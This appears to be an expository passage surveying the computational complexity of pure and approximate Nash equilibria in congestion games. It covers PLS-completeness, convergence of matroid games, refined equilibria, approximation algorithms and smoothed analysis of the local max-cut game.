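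*Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Kesselheim, 2020) gives an example with four players and an edge between every pair. The edge weights are 1 between players 1 and 2, 2 between 2 and 3, 3 between 3 and 4, 4 between 1 and 4, 5 between 2 and 4, and 6 between 1 and 3. Everyone starts on the left, where the potential is 21. If player 4 moves first, its cost drops from 12 to 0 and the potential drops to 9. Players 1 and 3 can then each lower their own cost by moving. If player 1 moves, its cost falls from 7 to 4 and play stops at a potential of 6. If player 3 moves instead, its cost falls from 8 to 3 and play stops at a potential of 4, the lowest possible. Both outcomes are pure equilibria, because a pure equilibrium only needs to be a local minimum of the potential, meaning that no single player's move can lower it.

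If every edge has weight 1, each move lowers the potential by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the number of edges. For other whole-number weights, the same argument limits the number of moves to the total weight. This bound is weak when the weights are large, because a single 30-digit weight fits on one line but can raise the limit to about $10^{30}$ moves.

### The class PLS

The complexity class PLS (polynomial local search) contains the problems of finding a local optimum for which polynomial time is enough to produce a starting solution, compute a solution's value, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. In a congestion game, the solutions are the outcomes, two outcomes are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy, and the value is the potential. Searching for a better neighbour then amounts to computing each player's best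 response, which in a road network is a shortest path.

A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if every other problem in PLS can be translated into it in polynomial time, and each local optimum of the new problem can be turned back into one of the original in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would solve them all, but nobody has found one. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a partition in the cut game that no single node can improve is PLS-complete. The cut game is a congestion game, so finding a pure equilibrium in a general congestion game is also PLS-complete.

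Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, had already proved this for general congestion games and for two narrower classes. The first is symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies. Their proof starts from any congestion game. For each player, it adds a new resource to all of that player's strategies, and then it lets everyone use everyone's strategies. Each new resource has zero cost with one user and an extremely high cost with two, so at an equilibrium exactly one player uses a strategy from each original player's set, and the equilibrium corresponds to one of the original game. The second class is network games in which players have different start and end points. Their proof for this class was very long, and Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, found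 a much shorter one.

The shorter proof first turns the cut game into a *threshold game*, in which each player chooses between a private resource and a bundle of shared ones. Player $v$'s bundle contains one resource for each of its edges, and each again costs 0 for one user and the edge's weight for two. The private resource costs half the total weight $w_v$ of its owner's edges. Players therefore have the same preferences as in the cut game, since each prefers the bundle when more than half of its edge weight leads to players who use their private resources, and its own private resource when less than half does.

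The second step represents the threshold game as a routing game on an $n\times n$ grid of one-way roads that lead right and down. Player $i$ travels from the left end of row $i$ to the bottom of column $i$, either through the grid or along a direct road reserved for that player. Rightward roads cost more in lower rows, so the lowest-cost route through the grid follows row $i$ to column $i$ and then goes straight down. The grid routes of any two players cross at exactly one node, which has the same cost as the resource the two players share.

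*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) notes that network games remain PLS-complete when all costs are linear. The threshold game shows why. If each shared resource costs the edge's weight times the number of users, the cost of player $v$'s bundle rises by exactly $w_v$. Raising the private cost by the same amount, from $w_v/2$ to $3w_v/2$, then leaves every decision unchanged. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (2015) proves hardness with linear costs for players who choose matchings or edge covers in a bipartite graph.

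Allowing players to randomise does not remove the difficulty. Finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one, because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. But *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding an exact mixed equilibrium in network games with linear costs is complete for CLS, the counterpart of PLS for local optima of continuous functions. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for CLS-complete problems either.

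### Hard to compute and slow to reach

PLS-completeness is evidence, but not proof, that no fast algorithm exists for finding an equilibrium, even for a central planner who sees the whole game. A fast algorithm for all of PLS might still exist. The results on path length hold whether or not one does, but they apply only to selfish moves. Fabrikant and colleagues show that some congestion games have starting outcomes from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so even a coordinator who chose the order of moves could not avoid a long path. The proof translates cut games with the same property into congestion games in a way that preserves path length.

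The exponential bound applies to particular starts in particular games, and other starts in the same game may be one move from an equilibrium. Small random changes to the weights of a cut game also make exponentially long paths very unlikely. Predicting where play will end can be harder than finding some equilibrium. Fabrikant and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

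In network games where all players share the same start and end points, an equilibrium is easy to compute but may still take many moves to reach. Fabrikant and colleagues compute one by minimizing the potential over all outcomes. They replace each road by $n$ parallel roads that carry one player each and cost $c_e(1),\dots,c_e(n)$. If costs rise with load, a minimum-cost flow of $n$ units uses the lower-cost copies of each road first, so its cost equals Rosenthal's potential. Standard algorithms find this flow in polynomial time.

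Their example has three players who travel from $S$ to $T$ through $X$, $Y$ or both. The costs for one, two and three users are 2, 3, 5 on $S\to X$; 4, 6, 7 on $S\to Y$; 1, 2, 8 on $X\to Y$; 2, 3, 6 on $X\to T$; and 1, 5, 6 on $Y\to T$. The minimum-cost flow sends two players through $X$ only and one through $Y$ only, with a potential of 15. Their costs are then 6, 6 and 5, and nobody can gain by switching. In this small game, best responses can also reach this equilibrium in two moves if the players start on three different routes, where the potential is 18.

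Best responses can take exponentially many moves in larger networks. Ackermann and colleagues start with a network game in which players have different origins and destinations, and every sequence of best responses from some initial state is exponentially long. They add a common origin, with a new road to each old origin, and a common destination, with a new road from each old destination. Each new road has no delay for one user, but if two players share it, its delay exceeds that of any route in the old network. When each player starts on its own pair of new roads, nobody ever wants to share one, so the players behave exactly as in the old game and every sequence of best responses from this start is exponentially long.

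Potential games outside routing can have the same problem. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a platform that pays each contributor from a fixed budget $B$, in proportion to how much the platform's value would fall if that contributor left. Contributor $i$ has a private cost $c_i$ and decides whether to take part. If $S$ is the set of participants and $v(S)$ is the platform's value, then $v(S)\prod_{i\in S}(1-c_i/B)$ is an ordinal potential, so better-response dynamics always stop. However, they can take exponentially many moves, and finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

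### Why matroid games converge quickly

A nonempty family of sets forms the *bases* of a matroid if it has the exchange property. This means that for any two sets $B$ and $B'$ in the family, we can replace any element of $B$ that is not in $B'$ with some element of $B'$ that is not in $B$ and get another set in the family. All bases of a matroid have the same size. The simplest example is the family of all sets of exactly $k$ resources, since swapping one resource for another always leaves $k$. With $k=1$, this is load balancing, where each job chooses one machine. Another example is the family of spanning trees of a network, which are the sets of links that connect all nodes without forming a loop.

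In a *matroid congestion game*, each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, which may differ between players. Ackermann and colleagues prove that best-response dynamics in such a game stop after at most $n^2mr$ moves, where $r$ is the size of the largest strategy. The bound does not depend on how large the costs are, or even on whether they rise with load.

In the proof, we list all $nm$ possible costs $c_e(j)$ in increasing order and replace each with its rank, giving equal costs the same rank. The ranks lie between 1 and $nm$, however large the costs are. We need to show that whenever a player lowers its total cost with a best response, the sum of the ranks of its individual costs also falls.

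Suppose that the player switches from basis $B$ to its best response $B^*$. A theorem about matroids lets us pair each newly chosen resource $e^*$ with a dropped resource $e$ so that replacing $e^*$ with $e$ in $B^*$ gives another basis. That basis cannot be cheaper than $B^*$, because $B^*$ is a best response. So $e^*$, with the player now on it, costs no more than $e$ did before the move:

$$c_{e^*}(x_{e^*}+1)\le c_e(x_e),$$

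where $x$ denotes the loads before the move. Since the player's total cost falls, the inequality must be strict for at least one pair. Each inequality compares just two costs from the list, so it remains true when ranks replace them. The player's sum of ranks therefore falls by at least 1.

The ranks can serve as the costs of a new congestion game. Its Rosenthal potential changes by exactly as much as the mover's sum of ranks, so it falls by at least 1 with every best response in the original game. This rank potential has at most $nr$ terms, one for each resource that each player uses, and each term is at most $nm$. It therefore starts at no more than $n^2mr$ and is never negative, so the players can make at most $n^2mr$ best responses. For load balancing $r=1$, so the bound is $n^2m$, which Ieong and colleagues proved in 2005.

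For example, suppose job 1 can run on server A or B, job 2 on B or C, and job 3 on C or D. Job 1's cost is 1,000 on A, and job 3's cost is 20 on D. A job on B has cost 10 if it is alone and 300 if it shares the server, and a job on C has cost 5 if it is alone and 90 if it shares. The possible costs, ranked 1 to 6 in increasing order, are 5, 10, 20, 90, 300 and 1,000.

| Move | Servers of jobs 1, 2, 3 | Mover's cost | Potential | Rank potential |
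|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A, B, C | | 1,015 | 9 |
| job 1 to B | B, B, C | 1,000 → 300 | 315 | 8 |
| job 2 to C | B, C, C | 300 → 90 | 105 | 7 |
| job 3 to D | B, C, D | 90 → 20 | 35 | 6 |

The rank potential always adds three different ranks, so it is at least $1+2+3=6$. It starts at 9, so play can last at most three moves, and here it lasts exactly three. The general bound is $3^2\times4=36$ moves. If the figure for a job on A were a billion instead of 1,000, the ordinary potential would start above a billion, but the ranks and the bound would stay the same.

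When players choose more than one resource, the proof works for best responses but not for every improving move. Suppose the list of costs is 1, 8, 9, 10 and 100, and a player switches from two resources that cost 1 and 100 to two that cost 9 and 10. Its cost falls from 101 to 19, but its sum of ranks rises from $1+5=6$ to $3+4=7$. This is not a best response, because the player could have lowered its cost further by keeping the resource that costs 1. In load balancing, each player chooses only one resource, so the proof works for every improving move.

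The result also requires that all players affect congestion equally and face the same costs. *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Ackermann, 2009) presents analytical and experimental evidence that best responses can be slow to reach an equilibrium without these conditions, even if each player uses only one resource.

### In what sense the matroid condition is necessary

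Ackermann and colleagues also prove a converse. If costs are never negative, a player never needs a strategy that contains another of its strategies, so we can remove the larger one. Suppose the remaining strategies are not the bases of a matroid. Then there are three resources $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a way to set the costs of the others, such that the player uses $a$ when it costs less than $b$ and $c$ together, and uses both $b$ and $c$ when $a$ costs more. A driver who can take either one long road or two short ones in a row faces this choice.

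The ranking of the three costs doesn't determine whether a player uses $a$ alone or both $b$ and $c$. If $a$ costs 10 and the other two cost 4 and 5, the player uses $b$ and $c$, for a total of 9. If $b$ and $c$ instead cost 6 and 7, they total 13 and the player uses $a$, although the order of the three costs has not changed.

Ackermann and colleagues combine players who face such choices into a binary counter. Each bit is a group of players that can move from 0 to 1 by passing through a reset state. While a group is in its reset state, all lower bits that are at 1 return to 0 and can then start counting again. The highest bit switches to 1 once, the next twice, the next four times, and so on. With $b$ bits, the groups switch to 1 $2^b-1$ times in total, while the number of players grows only in proportion to $b^2$. The costs can be set so that every move at least halves the mover's cost,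 so the length of the path doesn't depend on players making tiny improvements. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is also PLS-complete in general.

The converse assumes we can choose the costs and how the players' resources overlap. It also proves only that some sequence of best responses is exponentially long, and other sequences from the same start may be short. A particular class of games without the matroid property could therefore converge quickly.

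Small changes to a game can remove the matroid property. In *market sharing games*, players choose which markets to serve within a budget, and the players in each market split its fixed revenue equally. If every market costs 1 to serve, a player with budget $k$ can choose any $k$ of the markets open to it, and best responses converge in polynomial time. If markets differ in cost, a player may have to choose between one expensive market and several cheap ones, and Ackermann and colleagues build their counter from such choices. They also consider a game in which each player builds a spanning tree from virtual links, each of which is a fixed route through a shared physical network. The trees are bases of a matroid over the virtual links, but congestion occurs on the physical links, where the matroid property fails, and finding an equilibrium of this game is PLS-complete.

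### Reaching a refined equilibrium

Some pure equilibria depend on players never making mistakes. Suppose two players both receive 1 if they play top and left, and 0 otherwise. Bottom and right is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. But if there is even a tiny chance that the other player errs, a player gains by switching. Reinhard Selten defined a *perfect equilibrium* as a limit, as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, of equilibria in games where each player must play every strategy with probability at least $\varepsilon$. In this example, only top and left is perfect.

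In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) study best-response dynamics that take such mistakes into account. Each expected payoff is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, and players compare the constant terms first, breaking ties by the coefficients of $\varepsilon$, then of $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. They prove that finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete, so up to polynomial factors it is no harder than finding an ordinary pure equilibrium. In matroid games where all players have the same strategies, these dynamics reach a perfect equilibrium in polynomially many moves.

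The two kinds of dynamics can nevertheless differ exponentially in speed on the same game. In one construction based on a cut game, three players vote on which side of the cut each node goes, and all players receive the same payoff. That payoff includes a small penalty if at least two groups of three are not unanimous. Ordinary best responses soon make all but at most one group unanimous. A single voter in a unanimous group cannot change the result, so play stops quickly, whether or not the cut is locally optimal. If voters take mistakes into account, each vote matters, because another member of the group may err. The penalty is too small to outweigh an improvement in the cut, so play can stop only at a locally optimal cut. Reaching one takes exponentially many moves from some starting points.

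Play can also end sooner when players take mistakes into account. Take a cut game with a common payoff and add two players who each choose $d$ or $e$. If both choose $e$, everyone receives a large reward and a bonus for each player on the left side of the cut. If both start at $d$, neither can obtain the reward by switching alone, so ordinary best responses may follow an exponentially long path through the cut game. If players take mistakes into account, the small chance that the other player chooses $e$ is enough to make each switch to $e$. The players in the cut game then all move to the left side, and play stops after polynomially many moves.

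Perfect equilibria are also harder to recognise than ordinary ones. Computing each player's best response is enough to check an ordinary pure equilibrium, but deciding whether a given outcome is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even with three players who always receive the same payoff. Finding a perfect equilibrium in such a game is easy, because an outcome with the highest common payoff in the perturbed game gives one.

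## Is an approximate equilibrium reached faster?

An approximate equilibrium can be reached faster in some congestion games, but not in all. If all players have the same strategies and costs do not rise too sharply when one more player joins a resource, players who ignore small savings reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomially many moves. If their strategy sets differ, they may still need exponentially many. When costs are polynomials of low degree, a coordinator who chooses the order of moves can keep the number polynomial, but only with a weaker approximation.

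### Ignoring small savings

An *α-move* is a switch that cuts a player's cost by more than a factor of α. If players make only α-moves, play must stop, as in any potential game, and it stops at an α-approximate equilibrium. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, motivate this rule by supposing that anyone who switches pays a fee equal to a fixed percentage of their current cost. If players move only to save more than a fraction τ of their cost, then $\alpha=1/(1-\tau)$, so a 10% threshold leads to a 1.11-approximate equilibrium.

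Requiring each move to cut the mover's cost by a large factor does not guarantee that the potential falls quickly. A move lowers the potential by the amount the mover saves, which can be tiny even when the factor is large. If the potential is a million and a player cuts its cost from 10 to 1, the potential falls by 0.0009%. Players with small costs can therefore make many such moves while the potential hardly changes. If every move instead lowered the potential by at least 1%, a potential that started at $10^{30}$ and could not go below 1 would allow at most about 6,900 moves.

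For the same reason, an approximate minimum of the potential need not be an approximate equilibrium. In 2004, Orlin, Punnen and Schulz showed that for any problem in PLS, one can find a solution that no neighbouring solution improves by more than a small percentage. In a congestion game, this gives an outcome where no single move lowers the potential by more than, say, 1%. As Chien and Sinclair point out, this does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium, since the player with a cost of 10 may still be able to cut it to 1.

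### When all players have the same strategies

Chien and Sinclair found a class of games in which this problem does not arise. The game must be symmetric, and each resource must satisfy a *bounded-jump condition*: one more user raises its cost by at most a factor of β,

$$c_e(x+1)\le\beta\,c_e(x)\quad\text{for all }x\ge1.$$

Linear costs with nonnegative coefficients satisfy this condition with β = 2, and polynomials of degree $d$ satisfy it with β = $2^d$. The exponential cost $\beta^x$ also satisfies it. The condition excludes resources whose cost is zero for one user and large for two.

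Suppose there are $n$ players, costs are whole numbers, no player's cost ever exceeds $C$, and the player with the largest relative saving always moves first. Then play stops after at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{n\beta}{\tau}\ln(nC)\right\rceil$$

moves. With 100 players, linear costs, a 10% threshold and $C$ equal to a million, this is about 37,000 moves. Raising $C$ to a billion adds only about 14,000.

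The proof shows that the mover's cost cannot be much lower than anyone else's. Suppose player $i$ switches to $s_i'$, which changes its cost from $C_i$ to $C_i'$. Any other player $j$ could have switched to $s_i'$ instead, because all players have the same strategies. On resources that $i$ was already using, $j$ might have been one extra user, which raises the cost by at most a factor of β. On the other resources in $s_i'$, $j$'s cost would have been no higher than $i$'s is now. So $j$'s total cost would have been at most $\beta C_i'$.

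Player $i$ moved because its relative saving was the largest. Player $j$ could therefore not have reduced its own cost $C_j$ by a larger factor, which means that

$$\frac{\beta C_i'}{C_j}\ge\frac{C_i'}{C_i},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad C_j\le\beta C_i .$$

This holds for every $j$, so the total cost is at most $n\beta C_i$. Rosenthal's potential is at most the total cost, so it has the same upper bound. The mover saves more than $\tau C_i$, so each move lowers the potential by more than a fraction $\tau/(n\beta)$ of its current value, which gives the bound.

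The order of moves matters little. The same bound holds if the player who moves at each step is the one with the largest absolute saving, or the one with the highest cost among those who can make a large enough saving. If an adversary chooses the order but gives every player a chance to move at least once in every $T$ steps, play stops within $\lceil\frac{n(\beta+1)}{\tau(1-\tau)}\ln(nC)\rceil\,T$ steps. The bounded-jump condition can fail on a few resources, but $k$ exceptions raise the original bound to the power $2^k$.

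Chien and Sinclair also let each player have its own threshold. Players with high thresholds then move only a limited number of times, however low the other players' thresholds are, but their last move may come after a long time. In one construction, a single player with a high threshold has no reason to move until players with zero thresholds reach an exact equilibrium, which takes exponentially many moves.

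Even with β = 2, the theorem covers some games in which finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete. Chien and Sinclair warn against reading too much into this apparent gain from approximation. They obtain these games by adding constants to the costs, which leaves the exact equilibria unchanged but makes relative savings smaller. If a player can choose between costs of 1 and 3, for example, adding 1,000 to both makes them 1,001 and 1,003. The player still prefers the first, but with a 10% threshold would no longer switch to it. An approximate equilibrium of the altered game may therefore be far from one of the original.

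### Where the argument breaks down

If players have different strategy sets, the player with the highest cost may be unable to imitate the mover. For example, one player's strategies may all cost about a million while another player cuts its cost from 10 to 1 on resources the first cannot use. The mover's cost is then a negligible part of the potential, so the bound on the number of moves fails.

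Making the game symmetric does not help unless jumps are bounded. Fabrikant and colleagues convert any congestion game into a symmetric one by adding resources whose delay becomes extremely large when a second player uses them. If Chien and Sinclair's theorem held without the bounded-jump condition, this conversion would extend it to all congestion games.

The proof also relies on costs being positive. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues, 2011) studies resources that reward their users, for instance because an authority wants to encourage their use. If all costs are negative, threshold moves still converge in polynomial time in symmetric games with a suitable bounded-jump condition. If some resources have positive costs and others have negative ones, finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete.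 Large costs and rewards can then nearly cancel, so a modest change in the cost of one resource may be many times a player's total cost.

### Approximate equilibria are hard to find in general

*Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (Skopalik and Vöcking, 2008) shows that the fast result does not extend to all congestion games. Finding an α-approximate equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1, so even α = 100 makes the problem no easier in the worst case than finding an exact equilibrium. Some games also have starting outcomes from which every sequence of α-moves to an α-approximate equilibrium is exponentially long, even when jumps are bounded.

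Skopalik and Vöcking (2007), in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, outline the construction. It starts from the problem of finding an input to a circuit such that no single bit flip lowers the circuit's numerical output. Players represent the input bits and the circuit's gates. The players who supply a gate's inputs have much more at stake than the gate's own player, so their choices determine the gate's output and not the other way round. Because the output players have too little at stake to make the input players change, a further group of players with large costs acts as a clock. As the clock counts down, it triggers flips of the input bits that lower the output, and it can stop only when no such flip remains. Every switch in the game changes the mover's cost by at least a factor of α, so an approximate equilibrium is also an exact one.

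Scheder and Tantow (2025) give a much shorter proof in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*. They start from a list of clauses with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each clause contains up to four variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the true or false value specified for it. They prove that it is PLS-complete to find an assignment where changing one variable cannot raise the total weight of satisfied clauses. Each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, so whether a change raises the total depends only on the heaviest clause it affects. The weights can therefore be powers of $1+\alpha$ instead of 2 without changing which assignments are locally best.

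In the corresponding game, each variable is a player who chooses true or false, and each clause is a resource. A player uses the clauses that contain its variable but that its current choice does not satisfy. Clause $j$ costs nothing unless all of its variables fail to satisfy it, in which case it costs each of them $(1+\alpha)^j$. Suppose a player can improve the assignment, and clause $j$ is the heaviest one affected. Its cost before the switch is at least $(1+\alpha)^j$. Afterwards it pays for lighter clauses only, so its cost is at most

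$$\sum_{l<j}(1+\alpha)^l=\frac{(1+\alpha)^j-1}{\alpha}.$$

The player cuts its cost by more than a factor of α. For example, with α = 2 and $j=4$, its cost falls from at least 81 to at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. Every improvement is therefore an α-move, and an α-approximate equilibrium gives a locally best assignment. Each player in this game has just two strategies, and at most four players can use any one resource.

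In *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) weaken the requirement even further, asking only that no player choose a worst response to the others. They find that this is as intractable as asking for a pure Nash equilibrium.

### Which costs make the problem hard?

The hardness proofs need costs that rise steeply. Skopalik and Vöcking's original construction uses resources that cost nothing for two users and a large amount for three. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues reworked it in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) so that at most two players can use each resource. A linear function can then match both required costs, although it may need a negative constant term. For example, $99x-98$ costs 1 for one user and 100 for two. Finding an α-approximate equilibrium is therefore PLS-complete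 even for linear costs if negative constants are allowed.

Polynomials with nonnegative coefficients can rise this steeply only if their degree is high. Scheder and Tantow prove hardness for such polynomials, as well as for step functions and exponential functions, but the degree of the polynomials grows with the number of clauses $m$. A degree of $5m\ln(\alpha+1)$ is enough, which is about 550 for 100 clauses and α = 2. These proofs do not settle the case of polynomials with nonnegative coefficients and a fixed degree, which matters most for road traffic.

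### A short sequence of best responses

For that case, Caragiannis and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works when players have different strategies. With linear costs, it reaches a $(2+\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ once the number of players is large enough. With polynomial costs of degree $d$, the factor is $d^{O(d)}$, which is constant for any fixed $d$. The algorithm only chooses the starting outcome and the order in which players move, and each move is a best response.

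The coordinator first computes each player's *optimistic cost*, the lowest cost the player could have if nobody else were playing, and starts each player on the strategy that achieves it. It then sorts the players into blocks by optimistic cost, from highest to lowest. For linear costs and $n$ players, one choice of the algorithm's parameters makes the upper limit of each block $4n^4$ times that of the next.

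Play then proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, only players in blocks $i$ and $i+1$ may move:

- players in block $i$ move if they can cut their cost by more than a factor $p$, which is slightly above 2;
- players in block $i+1$ move if they can cut theirs by more than a factor $q=1+1/n$.

The phase ends when nobody in either block has a permitted move. The players in block $i$ then keep their strategies for good, and the next phase begins with blocks $i+1$ and $i+2$. Each block moves in two phases, first to come close to an exact equilibrium and then to correct only large discrepancies.

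This solves the problem of tiny costs because the players who move in the same phase have costs within a polynomial factor of one another, so each move lowers the potential of the game among them by a reasonable fraction. The number of moves grows no faster than $n^{11}$ for these parameters. With 1,000 players, $n^{11}$ is $10^{33}$, which is too many for a practical guarantee but far below the $10^{301}$ possible outcomes if each player has two strategies.

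It remains to show that later phases do not spoil earlier ones. Caragiannis and colleagues first prove that for linear costs, the potential at an exact equilibrium is at most twice its minimum. In the three-player example at the start, the ratio is exactly 2: the potential is 12 when everyone plays long and 6 when everyone plays short. For an equilibrium $s$ that is only $q$-approximate and an outcome $s^*$ that minimizes the potential,

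$$\Phi(s)\le\frac{2q}{2-q}\,\Phi(s^*),$$

which is still close to 2 when $q$ is close to 1.

Now consider the players of block $i$ who move in phase $i$, and ignore for the moment the small contribution of block $i+1$. Let $\Phi_0$ and $\Phi_1$ be the potential of the game among these players before and after the phase, with everyone else's strategies fixed. A player who cuts its cost by more than a factor $p$ and ends up paying $c$ has saved more than $(p-1)c$. If we count the users of each resource in the order of their last moves, we find that $\Phi_1$ is at most the sum of what these players paid just after those moves. So

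$$\Phi_0-\Phi_1\ge(p-1)\Phi_1,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\Phi_1\le\Phi_0/p .$$

Since $p$ exceeds 2, the potential would have fallen by more than half. But these players began the phase close to an exact equilibrium, where the potential is at most about twice its minimum, so such a fall is impossible. Once we include block $i+1$, we conclude that the players who move in phase $i$ must have had a very small initial potential among themselves. Their moves can change the cost of a player in an earlier block, or the cost of its alternatives, by only about $1/n$ of that player's optimistic cost. In later phases the changes are even smaller. When the algorithm ends, no player can cut its cost by much more than a factor of 2. For 1,000 players, the guaranteed factor is about 2.02.

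### Better factors

The *stretch*, the ratio of the potential at a near-equilibrium to its minimum, determines the approximation factor. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020) reduced the stretch in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, although Caragiannis and colleagues had thought their own algorithm was close to the best possible. In each phase, the players in the lower-cost block first respond to modified costs, which Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi choose using a version of the smoothness inequality with the potential in place of the total cost. This brings the potential closer to its minimum before the block's second turn, when players respond to their true costs.

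| Highest degree of the costs | Earlier factor | Factor with modified costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

Each factor in the table holds up to an arbitrarily small added ε. The figures in the last column appear to be the best known as of 2026, but achieving them involves some moves that are no longer in the mover's interest. With linear costs, a move that lowers a player's modified cost can raise their true cost by a factor of up to 1.61. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to an exact equilibrium for linear costs with nonnegative coefficients.

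When players have different weights, the approximation is weaker. In *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2012) report a factor of $(3+\sqrt5)/2+\varepsilon$, or about 2.62, for linear costs. For degree $d\ge2$, they run the algorithm on the related Ψ-game, which has a potential. The resulting factor for the original game is $d^{2d+o(d)}$, where $o(d)$ grows more slowly than $d$. As with modified costs, a best response in the Ψ-game may raise the mover's cost in the original game.

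Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz (2018), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses*, lowered the factor to $d^{d+o(d)}$ using only best responses in the original game. Their algorithm works from any starting outcome and relies on a $(d+1)$-approximate potential instead of an exact one. In each phase, players with high costs move only if this cuts their cost by more than a large factor $p$, while for players in the next cost range the threshold is slightly above $d+1$. The improvement is mainly in how the guarantee grows with $d$, as the formula $p=(2d+3)(d+1)(4d)^{d+1}$ still gives 160 for linear costs and 10,752 for quadratic ones. Even $d^{d+o(d)}$ is far above the factor $d$ at which approximate equilibria always exist.

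### Would players follow such a sequence?

These algorithms show that short sequences of moves exist, but players who act on their own need not follow them. In phase $i$ of the 2011 algorithm, a player in block $i$ who could save 40% must stay put because the move would not halve their cost, while players in the next block may move to save a fraction of a percent. Everyone else must wait, however much they could save. In a different order, players with low costs might settle first and then be disturbed repeatedly by players with high costs, as the higher bits reset the lower ones in Ackermann and colleagues' binary counter.

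Even without a coordinator, threshold moves can quickly bring the total cost close to its minimum in games where they are slow to reach an approximate equilibrium (*Fast convergence to nearly optimal solutions in potential games*). The exponentially long sequences depend on carefully chosen costs. Giannakopoulos (2023) proves in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* that if random noise perturbs the costs, threshold moves in any order reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomially many steps on average.

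## How long does convergence take in typical games?

Adding random noise to a worst-case cut game usually removes its exponentially long paths. In two-player games drawn entirely at random, best responses stop after a few moves if the players share a potential and usually cycle if their payoffs are unrelated. When players on a network adjust continuous levels of activity, play can converge quickly or very slowly, depending on the network and on how strongly neighbours affect one another. Each model makes assumptions that real games may not satisfy.

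### Adding noise to the worst case

*Smoothed analysis* measures how an algorithm performs on a worst-case input after a small random disturbance. It is unrelated to smooth games. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice, even though it takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. Similarly, the cut game has exponentially long paths, but they rarely appear in experiments.

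In the smoothed cut game, an adversary chooses the graph and a probability distribution for each edge's weight. The weights are independent and lie between −1 and 1, and no distribution may have a density above φ. With φ = 1/2, every weight must be uniform over the whole range. With φ = 1,000, the adversary can confine each weight to an interval of length 0.001, which is much closer to choosing the worst case. The bounds below hold with high probability for every starting outcome and every order of improving moves.

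An improving move raises the total weight of the edges between the two sides by exactly the mover's gain. With $n$ players, this total can rise by less than $n^2$ over all of play. If every move raised it by at least ε, play would last at most $n^2/ε$ moves, so a very long path must consist mostly of moves with tiny gains.

Any particular gain is unlikely to be tiny. It is the sum of the mover's edge weights, each with a plus or minus sign. If all but one of these weights are fixed, the gain lies between 0 and ε only if the last weight falls in a certain interval of length ε, which happens with probability at most φε. But a player with $d$ neighbours has $2^d$ possible sign patterns, depending on where the neighbours are, so ruling out tiny gains for all of them requires ε to be below about $2^{-d}$. Elsässer and Tscheuschner used this approach in 2011 to prove a polynomial bound for graphs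 where no player has more than about $\log n$ neighbours.

For other graphs, Etscheid and Röglin allowed some gains to be tiny and showed that a long block of moves is unlikely to have only tiny gains. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) explain the argument in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*. If the gains of $k$ moves were independent, all of them would be tiny with probability at most $(\phi\varepsilon)^k$. They usually aren't, but a weaker bound of $(\phi\varepsilon)^r$ holds if $r$ of the sign patterns are linearly independent.

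The signs also depend on players who stay put throughout the block, and these players have too many possible positions to consider each one. Etscheid and Röglin remove this dependence by adding the gains from two consecutive moves of the same player. Suppose player $v$ has an edge of weight $a$ to $u$ and one of weight $b$ to $x$, and all three start on the left. When $v$ moves right, it gains $a+b$. If $u$ then moves right and $v$ moves back, $v$ gains $a-b$, so its two gains add up to $2a$. If $x$ had been on the right all along, the gains would have been $a-b$ and $a+b$, which also add up to $2a$.

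Any $5n$ consecutive moves contain a block of some length $\ell$ in which at least about $\ell/\log n$ of these sums are linearly independent. There are at most $n^\ell$ possible sequences of movers and $2^\ell$ starting positions for them. The probability that some such block has only tiny gains is therefore at most

$$\sum_{\ell\le5n}2^\ell n^\ell(\phi\varepsilon)^{c\ell/\log n}$$

for some constant $c>0$. This is small when ε is $1/(\phi n^{C\log n})$ for a large enough constant $C$. Every $5n$ moves then gain at least ε in total, so play stops within $\phi n^{O(\log n)}$ moves. This *quasi-polynomial* bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$.

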